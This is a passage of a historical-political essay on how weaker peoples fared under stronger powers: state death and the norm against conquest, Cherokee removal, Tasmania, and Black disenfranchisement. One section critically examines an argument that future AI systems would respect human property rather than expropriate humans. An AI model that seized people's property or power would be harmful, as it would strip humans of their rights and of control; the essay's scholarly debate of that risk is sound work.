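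Ethiopia kept its independence mostly through its own military strength, though European rivalry had made it easier for Emperor Menelik II to buy modern rifles. In 1889 Menelik signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text made Ethiopia a protectorate, but the Amharic text did not. Menelik rejected the Italian version, Italy invaded, and his army defeated the Italians at Adwa in March 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence.

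Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, using aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia had joined the League of Nations in 1923, whose members had promised to protect one another's territory against aggression. But Britain and France wanted Italy on their side against Germany. The League's sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Ethiopia's vote in the League couldn't outweigh the interests of the strongest members. British forces helped the emperor return in 1941, after Italy had gone to war with Britain.

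### How often states died

We can't judge from a few well-known cases how often rivals spare the state between them, so the political scientist Tanisha Fazal assembled data on states since 1816. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to her book *State Death*, as cited in Linda Kinstler's *How States Die* (2026), 66 of 207 states had died by 2000, most of them violently. According to the publisher's page for *State Death*, nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That share is higher mostly because many of the 207 states began later.

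Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. She used event history analysis, which estimates how a surviving state's risk of dying at a given time varies with its circumstances. She accounted for each state's power and alliances and for changes after the Second World War. Power was only tenuously related to survival, so weakness alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

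Fazal's explanation is that the rivals can't make believable promises to each other. Even if both would be content for the state between them to stay independent, each fears that the other will seize it and gain resources and a better position from which to attack. Since neither can prove that it won't, each has a reason to act first. A joint partition removes the fear of being second, which may be part of its appeal. Belgium and Siam show that rivals can sometimes make such promises and keep them, but her result suggests that we shouldn't expect it.

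Brandon Valeriano and John Van Benthuysen proposed a different cause in *When States Die* (2012), which found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. If buffer states have more such disputes, their position might matter less than it appears to. The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested this in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), widening the data to include groups that control territory without foreign recognition, as Somaliland does. He found strong support for the buffer explanation and none for territorial disputes. He also found that buffer states were more likely to lose wars, and together these results make Fazal's finding look fairly solid.

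Any such count depends on what researchers accept as a state, and imperial rulers were also selective about which countries they recognized. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) describes a hierarchy of recognition in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. African and Asian countries that had only trade agreements with powers such as Britain and France were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, which hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain made treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there. Embassies may have given some protection by showing that a country was recognized as a state. Britain may also have chosen not to open embassies in places it already expected to conquer.

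About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Such resistance is a form of leverage, but it can take generations to work, as it did in Poland, which regained its independence after 123 years.

### Why conquest became rare after 1945

Fazal estimates that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. After 1945 violent state deaths almost stopped. She attributes this mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter made law. She also gives some weight to nuclear weapons, which made great powers more anxious to avoid war, and to trade, which let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing them.

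Nuclear deterrence can't explain much of the change by itself. It protects states that have the bomb and perhaps their allies, but many small states had neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally. It also doesn't explain why invaders who had already won stopped short of annexation. The Soviet Union put a friendlier government in power in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. The United States also left the borders of Afghanistan and Iraq intact. These invaders had already run most of the risks of war, so something else restrained them. A norm against annexation would explain it, though ruling through a local government may also have been easier.

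This restraint protects borders more than independence. Fazal classes the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although their borders didn't change. The restraint also does little for people whose own government mistreats them. She cites Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend his borders.

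The norm against conquest is harder to separate from American power, because the United States did much of the enforcing. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. In *State Death*, Fazal warns that a shift in American power or preferences could make violent state death common again. If the norm depends that much on one country, weak states have owed their safety less to a balance of power than to the wishes of the strongest state, a kind of protection Madison thought precarious.

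Some support for the norm of territorial integrity seems to come from fear of precedent. In February 2022, as Russia threatened Ukraine, Kenya's ambassador told the UN Security Council that African states had agreed to "settle for the borders that we inherited". Colonial governments had drawn those borders with little regard for who lived where, so many African states could face a claim from a neighbour and have good reason to defend the rule for others. But they could uphold it as UN members only after independence. When Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity at the end of the First World War, he supported independence for the Poles but did not respond to appeals from Egyptians and Indians.

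Other researchers doubt that the norm was ever as effective as Fazal suggests. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) used more comprehensive data and found that attempts to conquer part of a state, unlike attempts to conquer whole states, remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) found that other states had openly accepted conquests since 1945 as often as they condemned them, and concluded that fear of non-recognition probably isn't what made conquest rare. That conclusion may go too far, because the data would not include conquests that fear of condemnation prevented. Governments are more likely to try a conquest when they expect others to tolerate it, as India could when it seized Goa from Portugal in 1961.

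### Whether the norm is weakening

Fazal has become more pessimistic about the norm, which she describes in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) as a crumbling pillar of the international order. She considers Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine an outlier, and worries more that Russia will keep parts of the country and win recognition for them, which might tempt other powers to do the same. This is a real possibility, since the University of Maryland's *The Price of Peace in Ukraine* argues for accepting a new border to end the war.

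In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), the lawyers Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro are more concerned about the United States. They argue that President Trump's threats to take territory by force undermine the prohibition that his country helped to build. A May 2026 commentary from IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, lists two American wars against Iran, in 2025 and 2026, and attempts at forcible regime change in Venezuela and Cuba. Such regime change is compatible with a ban on annexation, as it was during the Cold War, but it is still bad for weak states because they had relied on the United States to restrain others.

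However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, judged the norm against territorial conquest "highly resilient", because most states still accept the borders that followed the Second World War. It noted that governments which use force usually feel compelled to offer a legal justification, though even this habit may be fading. The norm may also influence ordinary citizens. *Contemplating Conquest* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair) reports a survey experiment conducted among Israelis after Israel seized Syrian territory in December 2024. Respondents supported military control of the land more than they supported settling civilians there or annexing it. Because they were citizens of the state that stood to gain, the result is some evidence that sympathizers or respect for law can restrain a conqueror, but the survey did not test whether such preferences can stop a government.

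Goettlich thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply territorial integrity than to abandon it. In his nineteenth-century evidence, European governments respected colonial borders quite reliably while conquering the people on either side of them, so a weak state might take little comfort from the rule's survival.

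## Native peoples under constitutional governments: the Cherokee and the Tasmanians

In eastern North America, as in Africa, European empires competed for land, but for about two centuries they also competed for the help of the people who lived on it. France, Britain, Spain and later the United States had few soldiers in the interior, so each wanted Native allies against the others. Native nations had no vote in any of these governments, but they could take their warriors and furs to a rival.

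### When empires needed Native allies

The French called the country around the Great Lakes the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country. In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) describes how the French and the mostly Algonquian-speaking peoples there worked out common ways of trading, making alliances and settling quarrels. Each side often misread the other's customs, but these misreadings led to practices both could accept. White thinks such an arrangement requires that power be roughly balanced, that each side need what the other has, and that neither be able to raise enough force to get its way. The French governor had the most influence over his allies when he gave goods freely and settled their disputes, and he lost it when he used force.

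Other historians doubt that Native peoples had this much power. Gilles Havard argues that the French were in command and used mediation to manipulate their allies. James Merrell found that mediation failed on the Pennsylvania frontier. White answers Havard that mediation was slow and expensive, that its forms were largely Native, and that French officials new to Canada often rebelled against it. He accepts that few places had a lasting middle ground.

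It is also unclear how much of the protection came from rivalry between empires. When Britain took over France's territory in 1763, it stopped mediating, and the peoples of the Great Lakes rose against it in Pontiac's Rebellion. The British then returned to something like the French system. Since France had gone, they were mostly responding to their losses in the uprising, which gave the Great Lakes peoples leverage even without a rival empire. Rivalry became important again during the American Revolution, when Britain and many Native nations had a common enemy.

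In the south, the Creek leader Alexander McGillivray made a treaty with Spain in 1784, which helped him bargain with the United States six years later. Adelman and Aron argue in *From Borderlands to Borders* that contested zones between colonial domains decisively shaped how colonizers and Native peoples dealt with each other. They disagree with historians who explain the differences between frontiers only by each empire's original aims.

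The War of 1812 between Britain and the United States ended most of this. Britain had recruited Native allies partly by promising them an independent state. According to Oxford University Press's *What did the Treaty of Ghent do?*, British negotiators began in August 1814 by demanding 250,000 square miles of American territory for that state, over 15% of the country. They dropped the demand because Britain didn't want to pay for a longer war. The final treaty promised to restore the Native nations' pre-war possessions and rights, but Britain did not enforce it. According to the National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground*, British influence around the Great Lakes took about another decade to fade. After that, Americans saw little need for Native military allies.

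Nations that had helped the Americans did not do much better. Cherokees and Choctaws fought under General Andrew Jackson in 1814 against the Red Sticks, a Creek faction allied with Britain. Between 1816 and 1820 Jackson signed five treaties in which the southern nations, including these two, gave up tens of millions of acres. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. The Cherokees had been useful recruits during the war, but they could not make the United States keep treating them as allies once it had no serious rival nearby.

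### The Indian Removal Act

By the late 1820s some 16,000 Cherokees lived where Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina meet. They had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and many were farmers. Some held Black people in slavery, and the Cherokee constitution gave those people no political rights. The Cherokees were themselves outsiders in American politics, with treaties but no vote in Congress.

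Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land. In 1802 the federal government had promised to extinguish Native title inside the state in return for Georgia's western land claims. When the Cherokees refused to sell, Georgia added their land to its counties and declared that its laws would replace theirs from June 1830. It also barred Cherokees from testifying in cases involving white people, so a Cherokee farmer had little chance of proving in a state court that a settler had robbed him. Madison had expected the national and state governments to check each other, but that required a national government willing to act. Jackson, who became president in 1829, told the southern nations that they must either move west of the Mississippi or obey state law.

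Jackson then asked Congress for authority to exchange land in the west for their land in the east. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, trace the bill through both houses. In the Senate, Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey spoke against it for six hours over three days. He proposed a proviso that the tribes "shall be protected" until they chose to leave, as the Cherokee Phoenix printed it. The Senate rejected his amendments and one from a colleague, and approved the bill by 28 to 19 on 24 April 1830. All 24 of Jackson's supporters who voted were in favour, as were four of his opponents.

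The House came much closer to stopping it. Joseph Hemphill, a Pennsylvanian from Jackson's party, proposed sending three commissioners, from states with no claim to the land, to ask the nations whether they wanted to move. This would have delayed removal by up to a year. On 24 May the House split 98 to 98 on a motion that would cut off his amendment, and Speaker Andrew Stevenson broke the tie in favour of the motion. He broke two more ties, at 99 to 99 and 96 to 96, before the final vote on 26 May. The bill passed by 102 to 97, so three changed votes would have defeated it.

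Those three votes were hard to find partly because Jackson's allies made the bill a test of party loyalty. Many northern members had received petitions against it, and women, who could not vote, had organized many of the petition drives. Jenkins and Gray find that a member's ideology, estimated from his other votes, explains his vote on removal better than party or region does. David Crockett of Tennessee, whose opposition the Cherokee Phoenix reported, was one of the few southerners to break with Jackson over the bill. Northern sympathizers risked less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act* notes that many southerners called them hypocrites, since northerners had already overrun the Native peoples living among them.

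The Constitution also gave the slave states extra House seats by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people, who could not vote. The historian Leonard Richards argues that the removal bill would have failed without those seats, which is very plausible given its five-vote margin. Counting enslaved people thus increased the power of those who wanted to expel Native peoples.

Some voters punished members who supported removal. In districts that leaned against Jackson, those members won re-election significantly less often, and Jenkins and Gray conclude that no other vote in that Congress mattered as much at the polls. But the elections came after the bill had become law, and Jackson won re-election in 1832.

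Historians disagree about whether defeating the removal bill would have saved the Cherokees. Claudio Saunt suggests that opponents could have delayed removal until the financial panic of 1837, and then the growing conflict over slavery, obstructed it. Jenkins and Gray think this would have required a series of unlikely events. Defeating the bill would also have left Georgia's laws in place, since a deadlocked Congress could not make the federal government act against the state.

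### Two cases in the Supreme Court

The Cherokees next turned to the courts. They hired William Wirt, a former attorney general, and asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on their land. Georgia had already shown how it might respond when it hanged a Cherokee man, Corn Tassel, in December 1830, after Chief Justice John Marshall had ordered the state to answer Corn Tassel's appeal.

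In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Court ruled that it could not hear the case. The Constitution let a foreign state sue an American state in the Court, but Marshall wrote that the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign one. Two of the six justices who took part disagreed, and two more votes would have made a majority for hearing the case. But a ruling against Georgia would probably have set the Court against Jackson as well, and some congressmen had recently tried to repeal the Court's power to review state court decisions. Marshall hinted that the Court might protect Cherokee rights if someone else brought a suitable case.

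The Cherokees got their case before the U.S. Supreme Court through two American missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler. Georgia required white people living on Cherokee land to get a licence and swear loyalty to the state. Worcester and Butler refused, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years' hard labour. As convicted American citizens, they could appeal. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that the convictions were void.

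Georgia ignored the ruling. Jackson probably never made the reply often attributed to him, that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, but he did write to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". In a narrow sense there was nothing yet for him to enforce. The Court had ordered the Georgia court to reverse the convictions and then adjourned until the following January. The justices could take another step only after Georgia had formally refused, and federal judges had no general power to free a state's prisoners. Congress could have given them that power, but Jackson's supporters controlled the House.

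The Cherokees then lost their best chance because of a quarrel among insiders. In November 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Jackson threatened force and didn't want Georgia to take South Carolina's side. Many of the Cherokees' northern friends also put preserving the Union first. Politicians on both sides urged a settlement, so the missionaries dropped their case. Georgia's governor, Wilson Lumpkin, who had led the argument for removal in the House, released them in January 1833. Two months later Congress authorised Jackson to use force to collect the tariff in South Carolina.

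The dispute made Georgia more valuable to the president as an ally, and he had little reason to recruit the Cherokees, who had nothing comparable to offer him. The Cherokees' most active defenders got two white men out of prison, but Georgia kept its laws in force on Cherokee land.

### The treaty and the removal

Georgia had begun giving Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and settlers were moving in. A small group of Cherokees, including Major Ridge and his son John, concluded that their people would lose everything if they stayed. In December 1835 about twenty of them signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all Cherokee land in the east for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Neither John Ross, the elected principal chief, nor the National Council had agreed to it. They sent protests to Washington with thousands of signatures.

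On 18 May 1836 the Senate approved the treaty by 31 to 15. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so this one would have failed if a single supporter had voted against it. Because Jackson's party did not have two-thirds of the Senate, some of his opponents must also have voted for it. The two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block a treaty, but the Cherokees had no senators, and a senator whose vote could have blocked this one had little to lose by supporting it.

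Martin Van Buren, who succeeded Jackson in 1837, could still have postponed the removal. In May 1838 his administration proposed giving the Cherokees up to two more years. Georgia's governor objected and warned of a clash between state and federal forces, and Van Buren gave way. General Winfield Scott's soldiers and militia then forced most of the remaining Cherokees into camps, where disease spread in the summer heat. The last large parties reached the west in March 1839. Several hundred Cherokees stayed in North Carolina, partly because some lived on land outside the Cherokee Nation's boundaries and had a white merchant, William Holland Thomas, to speak for them.

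Nobody counted all the dead. The familiar figure of 4,000, about a quarter of the nation, comes from an estimate by Elizur Butler, the former prisoner, who travelled with the Cherokees as a doctor. Arcadia Publishing's *On This Day in History* treats it as a minimum. Records from the journey list far fewer deaths, but they are incomplete and leave out the camps. The demographer Russell Thornton thought 8,000 deaths were possible. He also estimated that without removal, over 10,000 more Cherokees would have been alive by 1840, including children who were never born.

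### Tasmania

Britain occupied Tasmania, which it called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803, partly because it feared France would claim the island first. Imperial rivalry thus sped up colonization, but the French never settled there, so the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no second empire to bargain with. White quotes the historian Henry Reynolds as saying flatly that there was "no 'middle ground' in Australia".

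The colony's governor answered to ministers in London, who answered to Parliament. Settlers had no elected assembly until the 1850s, so London could in principle have protected the Tasmanians without the support of a settler majority. It told its officials to treat them with kindness but made no treaty with them and recognised no right to their land. The Tasmanians were legally British subjects, but they could not give evidence because the courts would not let non-Christians swear an oath. The colony hanged Aboriginal men for killing settlers but hanged no settler for killing an Aboriginal person.

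The Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 in 1803, although some estimates are much lower or higher. Serious fighting began in the 1820s, as the colonists took the best hunting grounds to graze sheep. Convicts did most of the colony's work, so the Tasmanians had no labour to withhold, but they could fight, and they killed more than 200 colonists. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Tasmanians out, but the men captured only two people.

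In November 1830 the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned Arthur that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. A letter took about four months to arrive, and by the time this one did, much of the killing was over. Even at that distance, Murray could have ordered Arthur to stop granting land or to prosecute settlers, but he approved of most of what Arthur had done. The British government had authority over the colony and some sympathy for the Tasmanians, but neither it nor its opponents had much to gain by paying to protect the Tasmanians.

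George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as a negotiator, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender between 1830 and 1834. The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most of them died. In 1847 it moved the remaining 47 back to the main island. Many people in Tasmania today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, or from other survivors, so the common claim that the Tasmanians died out is false.

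Historians agree that the Tasmanian population collapsed but dispute the causes. Keith Windschuttle accepted evidence for only about 120 killings by colonists and blamed disease and the loss of women to settlers and sealers. Most specialists reject his count because colonists had good reason not to report killings. Nicholas Clements estimates about 600 violent deaths in the east of the island alone. There is little evidence of a major epidemic among the Tasmanians before 1829, so violence seems to have contributed more than disease during the war. Disease clearly killed most of the Tasmanians on Flinders Island. Historians also disagree about whether to call these events genocide. Reynolds doubts that the government intended to destroy the Tasmanians, while others think the foreseeable results of its policy are enough to justify the term.

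### Did taking everything pay?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses both cases to argue that taking everything from a weaker group is seldom rational. His claim that AI systems would have reason to respect human property depends on this. He thinks Thomas Jefferson had a better policy than Jackson. Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up intensive farming, which would let them live on less land and give up the rest. Jackson abandoned this, in Assadi's view, because of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other Native nations then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

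The contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is too sharp. Jenkins and Gray report that Jefferson drafted a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress exchange western land for Native homelands, and that he especially pressed the Cherokees to move. A history excerpted in Perlego's *Indian Removal Act* presents removal as a continuation of earlier land policy, since the government still went to great trouble to get signatures on treaties. Assadi himself says in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, that Jefferson's sales would have been semi-coerced. The change under Jackson was still real, because earlier presidents had applied pressure but had not used the army to expel the Cherokees.

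Removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida resisted it in a war from 1835 to 1842, in which the United States spent at least $30 million and lost about 1,500 soldiers. It is harder to show that distrust caused the later wars in the west, where settlers and railways were also taking land. Native nations signed many more treaties before Congress ended the practice in 1871, often because they had no better choice. Its reputation for breaking promises therefore did the United States less harm than it would have if those nations had had someone else to deal with.

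The gains were also large, but they went to particular people. Jackson predicted, in a message reproduced in *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal*, that removal would let Mississippi and Alabama "advance rapidly in population, wealth, and power". Planters got cotton land and Georgia's lottery winners got farms, while the federal government paid for the soldiers. So removal may well have been a bad bargain for the United States as a whole but a very good one for the voters who demanded it. Assadi replies to Filan that the country had a bad political system or that its voters had bad preferences. That may be true, but it means working checks did not make the country choose the cheaper policy.

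Taking Cherokee land did not make white Americans noticeably less secure in their own. In 1795 a bribed Georgia legislature sold speculators a vast area to the west, most of it Native homeland. The next legislature cancelled the sale, but in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court upheld the title of people who had bought from the speculators, despite the bribery, and Congress later compensated claimants. The Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties and a Supreme Court ruling on their side. White Americans had evidently adopted a property rule that covered only themselves.

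Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows in which taking everything was clearly rational, because the technological gap was enormous and the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom to negotiate. Settlers took the whole island, and nobody made them pay for it. But despite their small range of tools, the Tasmanians fought a costly war for years, and Robinson negotiated with their leaders. In 1846 Tasmanians on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, reminding her that they had made an agreement with Governor Arthur and kept their side of it. Arthur called it "a fatal error" that the British had made no treaty at the start, and his advice helped persuade the Colonial Office to seek treaties elsewhere. Taking everything was probably profitable for the sheep farmers, but Arthur, who had to fight the war, thought a bargain would have been possible and better.

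Assadi adds that the Tasmanians and the British never shared a system of property, which he thinks makes expropriation more likely. The Cherokees had become part of the American legal system to a considerable extent, and this helped them somewhat. They held off Georgia for more than thirty years after 1802, won a case in the U.S. Supreme Court and received some payment, and their government survived in the west. But their legal rights did not let them keep their land once a president, a state and a narrow majority in Congress wanted them removed.

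## Black Americans under one constitution, with and without the vote

The Cherokees never had a vote in Congress, so their history can't show how much difference one would have made. The history of Black Americans comes closer to a test, because their voting rights changed while the president, Congress, the Supreme Court and the states checked one another in broadly the same way from 1789 onwards. Black men in the South gained the vote in 1867 and lost it again from about 1890, and Black southerners in general got it back only after 1965. A civil war, two world wars and the growth of industry also changed the South, but two studies by economists partly separate the effect of the vote from these other changes.

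### Slavery and the balance between the states

The original Constitution avoided the word "slavery" but protected it in several ways. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and free states had to return people who escaped. The three-fifths clause gave slave states extra seats in the House by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people as population. In 1790 South Carolina had about 142,000 free people and 107,000 enslaved people. The clause added about 64,000 to the free population, for a total of 206,000. At one seat for every 33,000 people, the state got six seats instead of four. Such extra seats later helped to pass the Indian Removal Act. The clause also gave slave states extra votes for president, because each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress.

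The Senate gave the slave states something closer to a veto. Every state has two senators, and for thirty years politicians tried to keep the number of slave and free states equal. In 1820 Congress admitted Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state, and it roughly paired later admissions. When the House voted in 1846 and 1847 to keep slavery out of any land taken from Mexico, the Senate blocked the plan. Amending the Constitution was harder still, because three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. By 1860 there were 15 slave states, and if they all refused, abolition by amendment would have needed a Union of at least 60 states, ten more than exist today.

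These checks worked as intended for the people they covered. Neither section could dominate the other, so they bargained, and some of the bargains harmed enslaved people. In 1850 the North got California as a free state, which ended the parity in the Senate. The South got a harsher Fugitive Slave Act, which barred alleged fugitives from testifying and paid federal commissioners ten dollars for sending a person into slavery but only five for letting them go. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

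The Supreme Court gave no help. In 1857 it ruled seven to two against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live on free soil. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that no Black person, enslaved or free, could be a citizen and sue in federal court, and that the founders had regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He added that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Five of the nine justices came from slave states, partly because Congress had drawn the judicial circuits in the South's favour.

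It is hard to say how long slavery would have lasted without this balance, but Britain offers a suggestive comparison. Its Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, over the protests of Caribbean planters who had wealthy friends in London but too few seats to stop the bill. Parliament still paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved nothing. The American balance may also have helped some enslaved people. Without checks, the national government might have fallen entirely under the planters' control, and rivalry between the sections did leave free states to which people could run. But those who ran were a small fraction of the total, and the balance kept the rest enslaved.

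### War and Reconstruction

The balance of power had to break down before slavery ended. Eleven states left the Union in 1860 and 1861 after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any of them, and their members of Congress gave up the seats from which they could have blocked abolition. About 180,000 Black men then served in the Union army. Lincoln said in 1864 that if these soldiers went over to the enemy, he would have to give up the war within three weeks. Madison had warned of this kind of recruitment, but its scale was much larger than he could have foreseen in the 1780s. Even with the seceded states' seats empty, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, failed in the House in June 1864 and passed the following January with few votes to spare.

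After slavery ended, freed people would count fully towards the South's House seats, instead of as three-fifths of a person each. If only white men voted there, the defeated states would return to Congress with more seats than before, mostly held by Democrats. Republicans, the party of Lincoln, therefore had both a selfish and a moral reason to give Black men the vote. In 1867 Congress required most of the former Confederate states to let Black men vote. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made everyone born in the country and subject to its laws a citizen, and the Fifteenth (1870) barred states from denying the vote because of race.

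Black men voted in great numbers. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, cites turnout of 75% among eligible Black men in Louisiana in 1876 and 78% in South Carolina. They elected sheriffs, tax collectors and legislators, and the new state governments taxed property to build public schools, which the South had hardly had before. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) compares places by the presence of federal troops and of offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves. It finds that Black people made greater economic and social advances where federal enforcement was stronger, and that the difference lasted until at least the early twentieth century. The advances were weaker in cotton plantation areas. Troops and offices were not placed at random, but the proposed mechanism is plausible: Black political power raised local property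 taxes, which paid for schools.

White southerners who wanted to end Black voting turned to violence. In 1873 a white force killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, after a disputed election. Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) the Supreme Court overturned them, partly on the ground that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private persons. The presidential election of 1876 depended on disputed returns from Louisiana, South Carolina and Florida. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, took office and within two months ordered federal troops to stop guarding the last Republican governments in Louisiana and South Carolina. Historians disagree about whether the parties struck an explicit deal, but both got something they wanted, and Black southerners lost their protectors.

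### How southern states took the vote away

Black southerners kept voting after 1877. Democrats controlled the southern states through fraud, force and redrawn districts, but they still had rivals. Naidu notes that independents and Republicans won a third to a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s, and that Democrats sometimes had to offer Black voters jobs or schools. Federal lawyers kept prosecuting election crimes into the 1890s. The greatest threat to the Democratic leadership was the Populist party, a farmers' movement that in some states combined with Republicans and might have won with Black support.

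Divisions among white voters thus gave Black men some bargaining power, which is why many white politicians wanted to take away their vote. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven southern states passed poll taxes, literacy tests or both. The poll tax was at most two dollars, but voters often had to pay it six to nine months before the election, when sharecroppers had little cash. In some states they also had to pay for every year they had missed. Local officials ran the literacy tests as they liked. A delegate to Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901–2 said he meant to disenfranchise every Black man he legally could and "as few white people as possible".

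Louisiana adopted its version in 1898. To vote, a man had to be able to read and write or own $300 of property, unless he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, just before Black men in the state gained the vote. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The exemption addressed the precedent argument. Poor white men had reason to fear a literacy test, so the convention wrote a rule that visibly spared them. The reassurance was partly false, because they had only months to use the exemption and still had to pay the poll tax. White registration also fell, though far less than Black registration.

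Each national institution that might have stopped this let it happen. In 1890 the House passed a bill by Henry Cabot Lodge to strengthen federal supervision of elections. Democrats delayed it in the Senate, and a group of western Republicans who cared more about silver currency helped them set it aside. In 1894 a Democratic Congress repealed most of the existing enforcement laws. Republicans soon had secure majorities in the North and West and no longer needed southern votes. In 1903 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Jackson Giles, a Black man in Alabama, to his exclusion from voting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that if the state's white population really meant to keep Black men from voting, a court order would not stop it, and that Giles should look to the political branches.

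The Fourteenth Amendment called for cutting the House seats of any state that denied men the vote, but Congress never applied this penalty. Southern states therefore held seats for all their Black residents while letting almost none of them vote. This gave them more representation than slaveholders had under the three-fifths clause, which counted only three-fifths of the enslaved population.

### What losing the vote cost

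Some scholars have doubted that these laws mattered much. V. O. Key argued in 1949 that they largely formalized an exclusion that violence and poverty had already caused. The historian Morgan Kousser disagreed, because turnout and opposition had both survived the 1870s. Naidu's study supports Kousser and estimates what Black southerners lost.

Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Two such counties usually had similar soil, weather, crops and racial attitudes, but one state might adopt a poll tax years before the other did. If schools for Black children then got worse on one side only, the law is a likely cause. The analysis also removes permanent differences between counties and any shock that hit both members of a pair in the same year. These are the estimated effects of each additional poll tax or literacy test:

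| Outcome | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| Turnout for president | down 8–12% |
| Turnout for governor | down 20–22% |
| Teachers per Black child | down 10–23% |
| Teachers per white child | no significant change |
| Value of farmland per acre | up about 3.5% |
| Black population | down about 4% |

Turnout in presidential elections showed no downward trend before the laws and fell by about a quarter immediately after them. Farm output did not clearly rise, so land prices probably rose because owners were paying less tax for Black schools.

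Naidu used a model to turn these figures into gains and losses. In the model, politicians give less weight to a group when voting becomes harder for it, even if their prejudices stay the same. Schools for that group get worse, and some of its members leave. Naidu estimated the size of the loss from the number who left. Suppose a 1% cut in income would normally make 0.2% of workers move away. If 4% move away after disenfranchisement, their loss is equivalent to a 20% cut in income. Using the study's actual estimates, Naidu calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income.

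The rise in land prices measures the gain to a farmer who was only just willing to buy land. Farmers with more land gained more. If farm sizes follow a Pareto distribution (one with a few very large farms) with shape parameter *b*, landowners' average gain is the rise in price multiplied by 1/(*b* − 1). Naidu estimates *b* at 1.29 from farm equipment in the 1880 census, so a 3.5% rise in land prices implies an average gain of about 12%.

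The effects on voting and schools are better established than these income figures, which depend on the model and on the assumption that disenfranchisement drove away the same sort of people as low wages did. The study covers only 12 states, so another state law passed at about the same time could account for part of the effect. When Naidu also accounted for the secret ballot, which made voting harder for men who couldn't read, the effect on Black schools shrank and fell just short of statistical significance. In a simpler comparison that used every southern county, the rise in land values was about half as large and not significant, but the results for schools and elections hardly changed.

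Black southerners still had some leverage because landowners needed their labour. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that cutting Black schools further would drive the best Black residents out of the state and cause "a complication of the labor problem". The economist Robert Margo found that the threat of Black families leaving made some counties provide better schools than they otherwise would have. This probably explains why Black schools did not disappear. But Black children lost teachers after disenfranchisement, which suggests that this leverage protected their schools less well than the vote had.

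The one-party South also gained power in Washington. Its members of Congress rarely lost elections, so their seniority gave them control of important committees. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators blocked all three. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. According to Jones and Walsh (2024), one consequence of disenfranchisement was that the South lacked meaningful civil rights protection for much of the twentieth century.

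### Northern votes, protest and the Cold War

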